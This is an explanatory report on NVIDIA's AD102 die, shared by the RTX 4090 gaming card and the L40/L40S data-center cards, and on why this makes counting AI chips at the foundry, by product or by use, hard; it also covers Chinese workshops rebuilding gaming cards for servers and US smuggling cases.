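# Graphics dies sold both as gaming cards and as AI accelerators, and what they do to chip counts at the foundry

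## What a foundry can count when it makes a graphics chip

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs the same arithmetic on many pieces of data at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for games, but this kind of arithmetic also suits training and running AI models. Each GPU starts as a die, a rectangular piece of a silicon wafer that carries a complete circuit. Some companies use one die design, called a shared die, in both consumer and data-center products. Shared dies make it harder to limit or track AI by counting AI chips at the factory.

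TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, produces the AD102 die for the American designer NVIDIA. NVIDIA's white paper on its Ada graphics architecture lists AD102 as the chip in both the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the L40, a data-center card that NVIDIA recommends for graphics and for AI training and inference. Of two neighbouring dies on the same wafer, one can end up in a gaming PC and the other in a server running a language model. When they leave TSMC, the two dies are identical apart from stray defects, with the same circuit, 76.3 billion transistors and an area of 608.5 mm².

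TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Foundries are few, which makes them attractive to people who want to count AI chips. TSMC alone makes nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain*. A foundry also has to know how many wafers of each design it has processed, because it plans production and bills customers by that count. But an inspector posted only at TSMC would have missed AD102's predecessor, GA102, a 628 mm² die that Samsung made and that went into both the RTX 3090 Ti gaming card and the A40 data-center card.

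### From wafers to dies

A foundry's basic record is a number of finished wafers for a given customer and design. Turning wafers into dies takes a little geometry. Modern wafers are 300 mm across, and the dies along the rim are incomplete. AnySilicon, a website for chip buyers, gives a common estimate that allows for this. With wafer diameter d in millimetres and die area A in square millimetres, it is:

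Gross dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, and the second subtracts the partial dies at the edge. For a 608 mm² die the terms come to about 116 and 27, which leaves 89 gross dies. The estimate ignores the die's shape and the narrow lanes where the saw cuts between dies. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compared several formulas of this type with exact counts and supplied coefficients that make them accurate enough for practical use. An error of a die or two per wafer hardly matters here. The foundry could confirm a count of ten thousand wafers, which would carry roughly 890,000 AD102 dies.

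The number of those dies that work is much less certain. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026), a study of how manufacturing differences affect GPU programs, gives the expected number of defects on a die as the defect density of the process multiplied by the die's area, so larger dies have more defects on average. At an illustrative density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an AD102 die would have 0.61 defects on average. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is e^−0.61, or about 54%. About 48 of the 89 dies on the wafer would then have no defects, and the other 41 would have at least one.

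When a foundry makes graphics dies, nobody needs to have decided which will go into gaming cards and which into AI accelerators. The foundry's records can therefore give an exact wafer count without showing whether the dies are for gaming or AI.

### Testing and binning

The foundry first measures small test structures at a few places on each wafer to confirm that fabrication went as planned. Then, in the wafer test, a machine touches each die with fine probes, runs test patterns through it and stores the result in a file called the wafer map. The packaging line uses this map to pick out the good dies.

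The foundry may not be the company that runs this second test. AMD (2025), NVIDIA's main rival in graphics chips, says its own fully processed wafers often go to a separate assembly and test company. For its Vera Rubin AI systems, NVIDIA lists TSMC among its wafer and chip partners, alongside the Taiwanese firms SPIL and KYEC. According to t.media, KYEC is a testing specialist whose services for AI processors include both wafer probing and the final test after packaging. This doesn't prove that AD102 wafers took the same route, but it does make it unsafe to assume that a foundry holds the wafer maps for everything it makes. NVIDIA, as the designer, needs the results whichever company runs the test.

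The company uses the test results for binning, which means sorting dies by how many of their units work and how fast they run, then assigning them to products. A complete AD102 has 144 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the repeated blocks that do most of the arithmetic. The RTX 4090 uses 128 of them and the L40 uses 142. A die with ten faulty SMs can't be used in an L40 but may work in an RTX 4090. A die with one or two faulty SMs has enough working units for either, so NVIDIA might choose between them according to demand. Even someone with every wafer map could therefore work out only the maximum number of L40s, not the actual split between gaming cards and data-center cards.

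Binning also hides physical differences behind a shared product name. NVIDIA's H100, a data-center accelerator from the same period, has 132 active SMs and 12 disabled ones, but these totals don't show which 12 are disabled. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) describes the same practice in the later H200, where the active units are renumbered consecutively, which hides the original layout from software. A buyer can therefore count the active units but cannot easily reconstruct the die's original layout.

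### When fusing happens, and who does it

Fusing turns a tested die into a particular product by permanently switching off the parts or functions that the product does not use. It matters for a count because it is the first physical step that can deliberately make two dies of the same design different.

*Integrated circuit configuration system and method* (Van Dyke, Montrym and colleagues, 2014), an NVIDIA patent first filed in 2003, describes a version of this step. A testing system finds the defective units, and a controller on the chip disables them and sends their work to the remaining ones. The tester's program defines each performance level, including which defects are permissible at that level. Ways to disable a unit include fuses, wire straps and programmable memory. The patent also describes shipping a chip with working units turned off "for market segmentation reasons", and turning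 those units back on later if others fail.

The patent places the step at manufacturing test, which could still mean several points in production. The timing depends on the type of fuse. According to IEEE's overview *Chip Repair*, a laser can cut metal fuses only while the dies are still on the wafer. Electrical fuses work through the ordinary pins of a packaged chip, so a company can program them after assembly and even once the chip is in use. Most major foundries offer electrical fuses. A die could therefore be fused at the foundry, or at a test company before or after packaging.

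In 2025, some buyers of the new RTX 5090 found that a manufacturing fault had left their cards with 168 render output units (ROPs), which write finished pixels to memory, instead of the specified 176. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia explains the missing ROPs* included NVIDIA's statement that the problem affected less than 0.5% of certain RTX 50 cards. The hardware news site TechPowerUp (2025) recorded the same shortfall on cards from Gigabyte, Palit, Inno3D and MSI, as well as on the Zotac card first reported. Five board makers are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so the fault very probably arose before the chips reached them. Three days later, TechPowerUp (2025) noted that if fuses had disabled the units, owners and board makers could do little except replace the card. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5080 with missing ROPs takes a 12% performance hit* linked such faults to the routine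 fusing of large dies for binning.

Whoever runs the chip tests probably also sets the fuses, following NVIDIA's specification, and finishes before board assembly. Neither the patent nor the 2025 episode shows which company set the fuses on AD102, or at which test. Anyone designing a count would need to know this, because TSMC could in principle report dies by intended product if it does the fusing, but not if it ships unfused wafers to a test company.

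### Why memory gives some AI accelerators away

In packaging, a company mounts the die on a small board called a substrate, which connects it to the rest of the computer. The purpose of the most powerful AI accelerators becomes obvious at this stage because of their memory.

AI models need to move very large amounts of data in and out of the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) meets that need by placing stacks of memory dies beside the processor, inside the same package. Joining them takes advanced packaging, a group of methods for connecting several dies at much finer spacing than an ordinary substrate allows. TSMC's version is called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. In NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, such as the B200, CoWoS connects two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM, according to the electronics trade publication I-Connect007. Gaming cards are not built this way,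 so an inspector in the packaging plant could recognise such an accelerator by eye, and could check the number of accelerators against deliveries of HBM. Those deliveries would probably involve only three firms, since NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as the company's memory suppliers.

The foundry can find an even earlier clue in the die's memory controllers. A die with controllers for HBM cannot use another kind of memory. If a design has HBM controllers and the designer sells it only for data centers, the number of wafers, adjusted for defects, is already a fair guide to the number of AI accelerators.

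AD102 offers neither clue. It uses GDDR, a fast memory that comes in separate chips, which a manufacturer solders to the card around the finished processor package. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of GDDR6X and the L40 has 48 GB of GDDR6 with error correction, but in both cases the packaging line produces a single large die on a substrate, without the memory. Van Dyke and colleagues mention that a manufacturer can mark a die, in ink or electronically, with its performance level. A packaging company could use such marks to tell the bins apart, but an inspector would have to rely on NVIDIA to explain what each code meant.

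### Board, sale and use

The product's name is settled at board assembly, when the assembler adds the memory, power supply and cooling. An L40 is then easy to tell from an RTX 4090. It has twice the memory, and it has no fan because it relies on the airflow in a server. Serial numbers and shipping papers can now refer to a finished card. But far more companies are involved by this point, so the advantage of having only a few places to inspect is largely gone. NVIDIA's annual report lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as examples of the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products, and also mentions the separate board manufacturers through which it sells.

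NVIDIA reports its sales by market: data center, gaming, professional visualization (mostly workstation cards, for professional desktop computers) and automotive. In the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, data-center sales were $89.0 billion out of $96.2 billion, according to NVIDIA (2026). These figures are a poor guide to the number of dies, because data-center revenue includes networking equipment and whole racks, and a die in an expensive server brings in far more money than the same die in a gaming card. The other 7% of revenue could represent a much larger share of the dies.

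The first sale also doesn't determine how a chip will be used. Many of NVIDIA's direct customers are computer makers, system integrators and distributors, who resell the hardware. The final buyer can resell a card, rent it out or move it to another machine. NVIDIA recommends the L40 for cloud gaming and film rendering as well as for AI, so some data-center cards are used entirely for graphics. Every RTX gaming card contains tensor cores, which speed up AI arithmetic, and its owner can use them. Only the machine's operator knows what it is running, and that can change from day to day.

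### Three meanings of a count

"The number of AI chips" can therefore mean at least three things: the number of dies made, the number of products sold as AI accelerators, or the number of chips doing AI work. An invented example shows how much these counts can differ. A foundry makes 89,000 shared dies, of which 80,000 are usable. The designer sells 20,000 of these in data-center cards and 60,000 in gaming cards. A quarter of the data-center cards go to cloud gaming, and a fifth of the gaming cards run AI models.

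| Meaning of the count | Total in the example | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Dies made | 89,000 gross, 80,000 usable | The foundry for the gross figure; the test company or designer for the usable one |
| Products sold as AI accelerators | 20,000 | The designer and the board makers |
| Chips doing AI work | 27,000 (15,000 data-center cards and 12,000 gaming cards) | The operators of the machines |

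The first total is the easiest to check, but it overstates AI use by a factor of about three. The second depends on how the seller describes the product, and here it is too low. Calculating it also requires deciding how to classify cards like the L40, which NVIDIA markets for both graphics and AI. The third matters most for an agreement about AI, but no company in the chain has it. The three totals would be much closer together for a die used only in HBM accelerators. Shared dies cause the discrepancy, and its size depends on how many of them foundries make.

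### Measuring performance instead

A rule can avoid some of this dependence on names by asking how much computing a chip can do. US export controls use two such measures, along with limits on memory and interconnect bandwidth. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, at whichever number format gives the highest result. Performance density divides TPP by the area of the die:

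TPP = highest value of (trillions of operations per second × bits per operation)

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in mm²

For the RTX 4090, NVIDIA gives a peak of 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second. It also advertises double that rate for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the US rule uses the dense figure. TPP is 660.6 × 8, or about 5,285. Dividing that by the die area of 608.5 mm² gives a performance density of about 8.7. The 16-bit and 4-bit formats give the same TPP, because the chip does half as many operations when the numbers are twice as long.

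A foundry knows the die area, which is the denominator of the second fraction, but the numerator depends on later choices. The RTX 4090's 660.6 trillion operations per second is the product of 512 active tensor cores, 512 operations per core in each clock cycle, and a clock speed of 2.52 GHz. Binning and fusing determine the number of active cores, and NVIDIA sets the clock speed for each product. An inspector could still calculate an upper limit by assuming that all 576 of an AD102's tensor cores are active at the RTX 4090's clock speed. That would give a TPP of about 5,945, which a cautious inspector could assign to every die on the wafer.

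The finished products can fall well below the ceiling, and an AI accelerator can fall further below it than a gaming card. The L40 has more active tensor cores than the RTX 4090 (568 against 512), but NVIDIA lists it at only 362 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,896 and a performance density of about 4.8. The published figures imply that each core in the L40 does half as many of these operations per clock cycle as the same core in the RTX 4090.

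## The AD102 die in the RTX 4090, RTX 6000 Ada, L40 and L40S

NVIDIA sells the AD102 die in the RTX 4090, a gaming card; the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card; and the L40 and L40S, both data-center cards. It added the L40S in August 2023. The fastest of the four is rated for more than twice as much training arithmetic per second as the slowest, so a product's AI performance is hard to predict from the die alone.

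### What each product keeps of the die

A complete AD102 has 18,432 shader cores, the units that do a GPU's general arithmetic. They are grouped into 144 streaming multiprocessors (SMs) of 128 cores each, and the SMs are grouped into 12 clusters. The die also has 96 MB of cache, which is on-chip memory, and 12 controllers for off-chip memory. None of the four products uses all 144 SMs.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 6000 Ada | L40 | L40S |
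|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Gaming | Workstation | Data center, mainly graphics | Data center, graphics and AI |
| Active shader cores | 16,384 | 18,176 | 18,176 | 18,176 |
| Share of the full die | 88.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Memory | 24 GB GDDR6X | 48 GB GDDR6 | 48 GB GDDR6 | 48 GB GDDR6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | 960 GB/s | 864 GB/s | 864 GB/s |
| Cooling | Fans | Single blower fan | Server airflow | Server airflow |
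| Maximum power | 450 W | 300 W | 300 W | 350 W |
| Price | $1,599 at launch | $6,800 at launch | No public list price | About $12,300 at retail in 2023 |

The L40S price is an estimate based on ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA L40S is the NVIDIA H100 AI Alternative with a Big Benefit*, which the server maker Supermicro sponsored. The article gave a price of $32,000 for an H100 at retailers such as CDW, and put that at about 2.6 times the price of an L40S. The other two prices are firmer. PC Gamer's *Nvidia RTX 4090 'the new heavyweight champ' launches October 12 for $1599* gives the RTX 4090's price in its title. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada Now Available* listed the RTX 6000 Ada at $6,800 from NVIDIA, with a limit of five per customer, and at up to $8,600 elsewhere.

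Besides having fewer SMs than the full die, the RTX 4090 has 11 of the 12 clusters, 72 of the 96 MB of cache and one video decoder, compared with three in the L40, according to NVIDIA. A die with a fault in any of these parts may still work in a gaming card, whereas the L40 needs the full cache. TechPowerUp lists the L40's chip as AD102-895-A1, so NVIDIA uses separate codes for the variants.

Power and cooling separate the products less than one might expect. When NVIDIA announced the RTX 6000 Ada, HWCooling's *Ada Lovelace's almost final form* predicted that its 300 W limit would probably make it slower than the RTX 4090, despite its extra cores. In the final specification, its peak clock speed is 2,505 MHz, close to the RTX 4090's 2,520 MHz, so the extra cores put it slightly ahead in peak performance. However, it may not sustain that clock speed at 300 W through a long training run.

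The board doesn't completely restrict a card to one market either. The L40S has no fan, but it has display outputs, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils RTX 4000, 5000 Workstation GPUs, Along with New Datacenter Card* pointed out that an owner could put one in a workstation with enough airflow.

### AI throughput by number format

Most AI arithmetic is multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results, which the tensor cores do. Their speed depends on the number format. FP16 and BF16 are two ways of storing a number with a fractional part in 16 bits, and FP8 does the same in 8 bits. INT8 and INT4 store whole numbers in 8 and 4 bits. TF32 is a shortened version of the ordinary 32-bit format.

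The speed can also depend on how many bits the chip uses for the running total. If it multiplies 16-bit numbers and keeps the total in 16 bits too, rounding can erase small contributions to a long sum, so training normally uses 16-bit inputs with a 32-bit total.

The table gives peak rates in trillions of operations per second, without the sparse shortcut.

| Format | RTX 4090 | RTX 6000 Ada | L40 | L40S |
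|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit, on the shader cores | 82.6 | 91.1 | 90.5 | 91.6 |
| TF32 | 82.6 | 182.1 | 90.5 | 183 |
| FP16, 16-bit total | 330.3 | 364.2 | 181 | 362 |
| FP16 or BF16, 32-bit total | 165.2 | 364.2 | 181 | 362 |
| FP8 | 660.6 (330.3 with a 32-bit total) | 728.5 | 362 | 733 |
| INT8 | 660.6 | 728.5 | 362 | 733 |
| INT4 | 1,321.2 | 1,457 | 724 | 733 |

The L40S figures come from NVIDIA's data sheet, which lists 362 for 16-bit work without sparsity and 733 with it. Half of 733 is 366.5, the figure ServeTheHome printed at the card's launch, and this is probably more accurate than 362. The difference is too small to matter here.

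### The RTX 4090's half rate in training

The RTX 4090 runs at half rate in the format most used for training, which accumulates results in 32 bits. It reaches 165.2 trillion operations per second in that format, compared with 330.3 trillion when it accumulates in 16 bits. The RTX 6000 Ada reaches 364.2 trillion in both cases, according to NVIDIA's white paper for its professional cards.

The workstation card's extra cores explain only a small part of this gap. Dividing each rate by the number of tensor cores and the clock speed gives 128 operations per core per clock cycle for the RTX 4090, and 256 for the RTX 6000 Ada. Both cards use the same core design on the same die, so NVIDIA must be limiting the cores in the gaming card.

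It has done so for at least four generations. The next table compares the largest graphics die of each generation at FP16 with a 32-bit total, again in trillions of operations per second. The figures come from the two Ada white papers and NVIDIA's papers on the gaming and professional versions of its later Blackwell design.

| Die | Gaming card | Workstation card | Gaming card's share |
|---|---|---|---|
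| TU102 | RTX 2080 Ti: 56.9 | RTX 6000: 130.5 | 44% |
| GA102 | RTX 3090: 71.2 | RTX A6000: 154.8 | 46% |
| AD102 | RTX 4090: 165.2 | RTX 6000 Ada: 364.2 | 45% |
| GB202 | RTX 5090: 209.5 | RTX PRO 6000: 503.8 | 42% |

The most likely reason is commercial, since a gaming card that trained models at full speed would compete with cards that cost several times as much. Manufacturing defects wouldn't produce such a regular result.

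NVIDIA's Ada white paper did not show the limit. It listed 660.6 trillion FP8 operations per second for the RTX 4090 with either 16-bit or 32-bit accumulation. In the 2025 Blackwell paper, NVIDIA cut the 32-bit figure to 330.3 trillion. Anyone who used the earlier paper to estimate the card's FP8 training capacity would have got twice the later value. The lower figure does not change the card's TPP, because the card still reaches 660.6 trillion with 16-bit accumulation.

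### Do the L40 and L40S really differ by a factor of two?

NVIDIA's published figures put the L40's tensor throughput at half the L40S's in every format except INT4. The L40 data sheet (NVIDIA, 2023) gives 181 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 362 trillion at 8 bits. Lenovo Press's guide to the L40 gives the same 181 trillion for FP16 with a 16-bit running total and for BF16 with a 32-bit one. The L40's limit therefore applies at both lengths, whereas the RTX 4090's applies only when the running total is 32-bit.

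Clock speed can't explain the gap, even though the L40S has an extra 50 W and ServeTheHome described it as an L40 that NVIDIA had retuned for AI, with more power going to the AI parts of the chip. The two cards have the same number of shader cores, and their ordinary 32-bit rates differ by only about 1%, so their peak clocks must be nearly equal. At the 2,490 MHz that TechPowerUp lists for the L40, each of its tensor cores does 128 16-bit operations per cycle, compared with about 256 in the L40S.

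StorageReview's *NVIDIA L40S for Omniverse* lists the L40 at 724 trillion FP16 operations and 1,448 trillion FP8 operations per second with sparsity, which is within about 1% of the L40S and exactly twice NVIDIA's sparse figures for the L40. Someone may have mistaken NVIDIA's sparse figures for dense ones and doubled them again. NVIDIA's white paper and data sheet agree with each other and with Lenovo, but Lenovo probably copied its numbers from NVIDIA, so these are closer to one source than to three.

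A direct measurement would be better. A reader's comment under The Next Platform's *What To Do When You Can't Get Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023) cites results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, in which eight L40 cards trained a recommendation model in 25 minutes and eight L40S cards in 23. This is weak evidence against a twofold gap, because recommendation models spend much of their time looking things up in large tables in memory, and both cards have the same memory bandwidth, 864 GB/s. A language model with large batches of 16-bit arithmetic would be a fairer test.

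The INT4 figures are odd as well. The L40, like the RTX 4090 and RTX 6000 Ada, doubles its speed from INT8 to INT4, but the L40S stays at 733 trillion, so the two data-center cards are almost equal at INT4. A user asked about this on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Tensor core differences between L40 and L40S?*, but the thread has no answer. The factor of two is probably real, since NVIDIA has published it more than once, but its cause is unknown.

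### Estimating AI capacity from a die count

Suppose an inspector knows that a foundry made exactly 100,000 AD102 dies, each good enough for any of the four products. Their combined peak speed would still depend on which product NVIDIA put them in, as this table shows in quintillions (10¹⁸) of operations per second.

| If all 100,000 dies became | BF16, 32-bit total | INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 16.5 | 66.1 |
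| L40 | 18.1 | 36.2 |
| L40S | 36.2 | 73.3 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | 36.4 | 72.9 |

For training, the highest total is 2.2 times the lowest. Knowing how many dies went to each market would only partly narrow this range, because the two data-center cards, the L40 and L40S, differ in speed. The L40 is only about 10% faster than the RTX 4090 in the usual training format, and it is 45% slower at INT8, a format for running finished models. The L40S is about twice as fast as the L40 in both formats. To estimate capacity, the inspector would need to know the number of each product and choose a number format before adding up the cards' speeds.

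The inspector could instead go back to the upper limit for a complete die at the RTX 4090's clock speed, assuming that NVIDIA has not slowed the cores down. That limit is about 372 trillion BF16 operations per second. The L40S and RTX 6000 Ada come within a few percent of it, but the RTX 4090 reaches only 44%. Using the limit would be safe if the agreement were mainly meant to avoid missing capacity. But if the agreement also capped total computing power, each gaming card would count toward the cap at more than twice its actual performance.

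TPP has a similar bias because it doesn't reflect a limit that applies only to some formats. The RTX 4090's TPP is 5,285, or 90% of the L40S's roughly 5,864, but the gaming card is only 46% as fast in BF16 with 32-bit accumulation.

These are also peak rates for arithmetic alone. Memory capacity determines whether a model fits on the card. A model with 30 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each needs 30 GB for them, so it would fit on a single L40S but would have to be split between two RTX 4090s.

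### Why one design serves several markets

Designing a chip as complex as AD102 and making its masks, the patterned plates a foundry uses to print each layer of the circuit, are both expensive. These costs are nearly the same for a thousand dies as for a million. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design and its masks cost $300 million, and that gamers buy a million dies and data centers buy 100,000. With a separate design for each market, the fixed cost would be $300 per gaming die and $3,000 per data-center die. With a shared design, it would be about $273 for every die, so the smaller market would save more per die.

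One design can also reach several markets quickly. NVIDIA announced the gaming, workstation and server versions of AD102 in the same week of September 2022. The Next Platform (2022) had not expected a server version so soon and described it as a passively cooled variant of the workstation card. The same article shows that NVIDIA does not share every design. GH100, the die in the H100, has 80 billion transistors, only slightly more than AD102, but NVIDIA designed it separately for AI training and scientific simulation. A large enough market, or one that needs something like HBM, can justify its own die.

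Sharing a die across products also makes it easier to sell imperfect dies, which were 41 of the 89 on an AD102 wafer in the earlier illustration. The Next Platform doubted that NVIDIA could ship any GPU with every core active, because such small transistors are hard to make without faults. The RTX 4090 can use many of the imperfect dies, and some may go into the RTX 5000 workstation card, which The Next Platform also lists as an AD102 product.

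The third advantage is that NVIDIA can move stock to whoever pays more. A die good enough for all four products brings in $1,599 at retail in an RTX 4090, $6,800 in an RTX 6000 Ada and perhaps $12,300 in an L40S. The expensive cards have twice the memory, but that probably explains at most a small part of the difference. NVIDIA has good reason to fill orders for those cards first, and it can wait to decide until shortly before it fuses the chips. The price gap can last only if some AI buyers choose the expensive cards. Gaming cards' half rate, smaller memory and driver licence, which bars most data-center use, discourage AI buyers from choosing them instead.

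The H100 shortage of 2023 gave NVIDIA a reason to send more AD102 dies to data centers, and the L40S gave it a way to do so. By late 2023, according to The Next Platform, buyers were waiting about six months for an H100. NVIDIA had launched the L40S that August, using a die that was already in production, and had certified it for both training and inference. An executive at Liqid told The Next Platform that the H100 was two to three times as fast as the L40S but cost about three times as much and was hard to get. Liqid had an interest in this comparison, since it was selling systems with up to 16 L40S cards. NVIDIA does not break down its sales by die, so the number of dies it diverted from gaming is unknown.

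### Earlier shared dies and other makers

NVIDIA was using the same dies in gaming and data-center cards well before AD102. TU104, a 545 mm² die from the Turing generation, went into both the RTX 2080 Super gaming card and the T4, a small data-center card that draws only 70 W. The RTX 2080 Super has 48 SMs enabled and the T4 has 40, so some dies too faulty for the gaming card could have worked in the data-center card. The reverse is usually true of AD102. An inspector therefore can't assume that the best dies always go to data centers.

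With GA102, the number of active units may not distinguish gaming cards from data-center cards. The RTX 3090 has 82 SMs and the A40 has 84, but the later RTX 3090 Ti also has 84. The A40 is still faster for training, at about 150 trillion FP16 operations per second with 32-bit accumulation, compared with about 80 trillion for the RTX 3090 Ti. The A40's tensor cores run at their full rate, so NVIDIA has not always slowed down its graphics-oriented data-center cards.

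AMD also used one die, Vega 20, in both the Radeon VII, a 2019 gaming card, and the Radeon Instinct MI50, a data-center accelerator. Both cards have HBM, so even a die with HBM controllers can end up in a gaming PC.

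## Gaming cards rebuilt for AI servers in China

NVIDIA and the board maker decide which market a die is for before the gaming card reaches a shop. Workshops in China later repurpose some of these dies by moving the chip and memory from a finished card to a board that fits more easily into a server. This work became publicly known in late 2023, soon after a US rule, announced that October, required a licence to ship the RTX 4090 to China.

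### What the workshops change

In November 2023, Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* described one factory, based on posts on Baidu's Tieba forums. Workers took apart RTX 4090 cards and moved the AD102 chips and GDDR6X memory to more compact boards. They then fitted each board with a blower, a cooler that pushes air along the card and out of the back. The empty boards and old coolers sold second-hand, sometimes for less than $50.

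An RTX 4090 can run AI models without being rebuilt, but its size is a problem in a server. Some board makers give the card such a large cooler that it fills four expansion slots, while a typical blower card fills two. A machine with eight slots of space could therefore hold four cards converted to blower coolers, instead of two unconverted ones.

The workshops don't alter NVIDIA's chip, and simply moving it to a new board adds no memory. The new board also won't remove the half rate in training if, as seems likely, NVIDIA built that limit into the chip. The result is technically much closer to a slimmer RTX 4090 than to an L40S, although the workshops call it an "AI accelerator".

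The photographs are good evidence that the trade exists and that it went beyond hobbyists, since they show pallets of cards from Gainward and Palit, along with models from Asus, Colorful, Zotac and Gigabyte. But nobody can tell from a few pallets how many cards a factory handles in a month. A blower also doesn't prove that a card is a conversion, because Manli, MSI and AFOX all made RTX 4090s with blowers.

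The factory had reportedly received its cards before the ban. If so, the cards had entered China lawfully, and "sidestepping" is the wrong word for rebuilding them, as a reader pointed out under the article. Conversion is separate from smuggling, since a workshop can convert a lawfully imported card and a smuggled card can go into a server unconverted.

The work was probably worth doing because gaming cards were still much cheaper than an L40S, which retailed for roughly $12,300 in the US. An RTX 4090 cost more than $2,700 in China by then, compared with $1,599 at its US launch, and the older RTX 3090 had risen 40% to $986. Some of that increase may have come from gamers buying in a hurry.

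### One factory's figures

The only monthly figures come from Financial Times interviews with factory managers, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. One factory processed about 1,000 GeForce cards in November 2023, and a manager there said he was responsible for taking apart more than 4,000 in December.

These numbers come from the business itself, and a manager may exaggerate to impress customers. They count cards taken apart, which may be more than the number of working accelerators sold. They also cover GeForce cards in general, and the summary doesn't give the share for the RTX 4090, the most popular model for conversion.

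The fourfold rise is also hard to extrapolate to later months. December came just after the new controls, when the factories had stock and many buyers had lost their usual supply. A factory that relied on cards imported before the ban would eventually run out. Managers were already looking for a replacement and had bought batches of the RTX 4090D, a slower version that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. It was expected to be only about 5% slower in games, but the Financial Times reported that NVIDIA's changes might leave it too weak to train large language models.

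Nobody has published what share of RTX 4090s workshops converted, and the available figures narrow it down only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that NVIDIA's partners sold a million RTX 4090s worldwide.

| Assumption | Cards converted | Share of a million |
|---|---|---|
| One factory, November and December 2023 only | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| One factory at the December rate for a year | 48,000 | 4.8% |
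| Ten factories at the December rate for a year | 480,000 | 48% |

The last row is unlikely, because ten factories would have needed nearly half a million cards in a country that could no longer import them freely. But the estimate depends most on the number of factories, which the two Tom's Hardware articles give only as "several" and "many".

Even a perfect count of conversions would leave out some gaming cards used for AI, because a buyer with enough space can use an RTX 4090 without modifying it. The count could also include cards that were already used for AI before a workshop rebuilt them to save space.

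### Repair shops and middlemen in 2025

By 2025 workshops were rebuilding the RTX 5090 in the same way, and someone filmed a production line working on the cards. Film of a production line is better evidence of organised work than a photograph of pallets because it can show people repeating the same job on many cards, but it can't show monthly output or who the customers are.

The fullest reporting from that year is Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), which the American hardware reviewers released as a video in August and an article in December. They booked 20 days of hotels in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan, and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews. They spoke to middlemen, traders, users, repair shops and a professor with a pile of GPUs that are now under export control. The professor stressed that he had obtained them legally.

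Repair shops also salvage chips from dead boards and rebuild them by hand into working cards, sometimes with more memory than NVIDIA's own version. For large models, the extra memory matters more than a slimmer cooler. Because a die can outlast its original card, a count that treats failed gaming cards as scrap would miss some dies that later run in other machines.

These shops are ordinary repair businesses that sometimes work on export-controlled GPUs, and Gamers Nexus did not describe them as part of a criminal network. Buying such a GPU inside China is not illegal there, as the US law applies to the export. The reporters also met someone in the United States who bought video cards for their GPUs and sent the GPUs to Chinese companies, which breaks US export law.

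Interviews of this kind are good at showing how a trade works but much worse at measuring its size. The reporters found their sources by introduction, each person leading to at least one more, and people who know each other tend to be in the same part of the business. Gamers Nexus put the market at billions of dollars a year, but that figure covers high-end AI GPUs generally, and most of the money could easily be in data-center accelerators. The team also has strong opinions about NVIDIA, which it accuses of playing all sides, so its conclusions about the company deserve more caution than its descriptions of work at the bench.

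Less is known about what the rebuilt cards do once installed. The managers who spoke to the Financial Times said their main customers were public enterprises and small AI laboratories that had not stockpiled enough accelerators before the October controls. Those customers are consistent with AI work, but this doesn't show whether the cards train models or run finished ones. Customers may also have used some cards for ordinary graphics or scientific computing. No source lists the converted cards and the jobs they run.

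### Gaming cards in US smuggling cases

Court cases provide dates, sums and documents that prosecutors may have to defend before a judge. Two of these cases reportedly involve gaming cards.

The first is from August 2025, when US authorities arrested two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small Californian company. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, they exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without licences between October 2022 and July 2025. The department cited a shipment from December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones. These are allegations, and neither defendant had entered a plea when the department announced the case.

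The department's announcement does not name the RTX 4090. It quotes a description of one chip as "designed specifically for AI applications", which fits the H100 much better. Manufacturing Digital's *Two Charged With Exporting NVIDIA AI Chips to China* lists both H100s and GeForce RTX 4090s among the alleged exports, but not how many of each. The total value isn't enough to work out the split, because $10 million would buy about 310 H100s at the 2023 retail price of $32,000, or more than 6,000 RTX 4090s at their launch price.

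In a second, larger case, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, another Californian company, on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes the goods as high-end servers with American GPUs "commonly used for Super Intelligence (SI) applications", SI being the current US government term for AI. Prosecutors allege that he and others bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 and got them to China using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two foreign companies between January and October 2024, according to the indictment as reported in *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026).

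*RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named* (Connor, 2026) linked both gaming cards to the case. But the RTX 5090 went on sale only in January 2025, so servers bought in 2023 and 2024 can't have contained it. Prosecutors may have mentioned it for another reason, perhaps as an example of a controlled product. The RTX 4090 was available throughout the period, so some of the servers could have contained it.

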